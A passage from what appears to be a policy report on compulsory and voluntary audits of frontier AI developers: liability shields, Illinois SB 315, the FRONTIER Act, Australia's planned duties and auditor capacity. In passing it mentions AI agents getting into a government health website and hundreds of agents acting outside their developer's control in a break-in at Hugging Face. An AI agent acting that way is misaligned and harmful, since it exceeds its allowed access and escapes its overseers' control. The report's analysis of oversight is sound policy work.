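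Supporters of a shield can reply that lawsuits work less well than this example assumes. Victims may not know which model a criminal used, or may not be able to prove that the developer was careless. If they recovered only a quarter of their losses, the safeguard would save the developer $12.5 million, so even a fully liable developer would not buy it. A certificate that required the safeguard would then do more good than the threat of a lawsuit.

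The reply supports some legal reward, but not immunity. If victims could recover all their losses and the certificate halved what the developer owed, the safeguard would still be worth buying because it would save the developer $25 million. A law could also cancel the protection if the developer had misled its assessor or ignored a danger it knew about. But any protection leaves somebody else with the loss. The hospital in the earlier example would have to pay for its own recovery unless the law also provided insurance or a compensation fund.

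### Making audits compulsory

Several governments have moved toward requiring outside checks:

| Measure | Who would face checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 and sent to the governor, who indicated that he would sign |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest frontier developers in the United States | Introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026; still a bill |
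| Australia's plan | Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia | Announced on 10 November 2026, without a draft law or start date |

The Illinois measure has almost certainly become law. Governor JB Pritzker supported it, and a bill there becomes law without the governor's signature unless he vetoes it within 60 days of receiving it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, presumably California, New York and Illinois.

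SB 315 largely copies SB 53 but restores the annual audit that California dropped. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors may see any material they reasonably need. They must describe significant departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose their own conflicts of interest. State officials can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary. But because the audit tests compliance, a developer could make it easier to pass by writing a vaguer framework.

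The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed IVOs. It grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Under that draft, an IVO would also have judged whether a developer's framework was adequate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the draft would also have let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

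Australia announced its plan for mandatory AI safety duties on the day it published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly and publishing a safety framework. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The government has not said how large these would be or which companies would count as frontier developers.

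### What compulsion does to the signal

Developers with a lot to hide are less likely to volunteer for a demanding assessment, so buyers can learn something about a developer from its decision to volunteer. Once every developer has to undergo the same audit, buyers can no longer use participation to distinguish one developer from another.

This loss may be small. The Global Network Initiative's record shows that a voluntary scheme can give every member the same favourable result. Buyers can still learn from a compulsory audit if the findings are public and detailed enough to compare. A government could also set a compulsory minimum and leave room for a voluntary certificate above it. California considered this in SB 813, which in June 2026 provided for both a minimum standard and an "advanced safety standard", but the final law contains neither.

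Compulsory audits also cover developers that would never apply for a certificate. A developer that delays a model for a voluntary assessment may lose its lead, but it loses much less if the law makes its rivals wait for the same assessment. This may be one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, though large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. A revenue threshold still leaves out a small developer with a very capable model, and an American state would struggle to enforce its rules against a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

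There may not be enough auditors to do the work. Business groups opposing another Californian bill described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". ARI agrees that no healthy market of verifiers exists, but concludes that government examiners should begin the work. Private verifiers would join later, in areas where the regulator certified that there were enough qualified ones. Eventually each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Only the government would judge whether a framework was good enough, and new standards could not allow lower safety margins than earlier ones, so a developer could no longer escape a promise by rewriting it.

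ARI's plan would give the government a great deal of power, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how an administration might misuse it. ARI claims that the Trump administration has been blocking model releases on unspecified criteria. To guard against misuse, ARI would set out emergency powers in law and involve the courts. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

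Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wants compulsory checks for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and voluntary certificates with legal and commercial rewards for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom has an interest in the outcome, since it told the Senate committee that it was qualified to become a certifier. Still, the division fits the evidence that reputation deters less when the victims are strangers. The boundary would be hard to draw in practice. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed one company's property, but it also involved hundreds of agents acting outside their developer's control. A law that divided the two kinds of risk would have to specify which rules applied before anyone knew how far such an attack would go.
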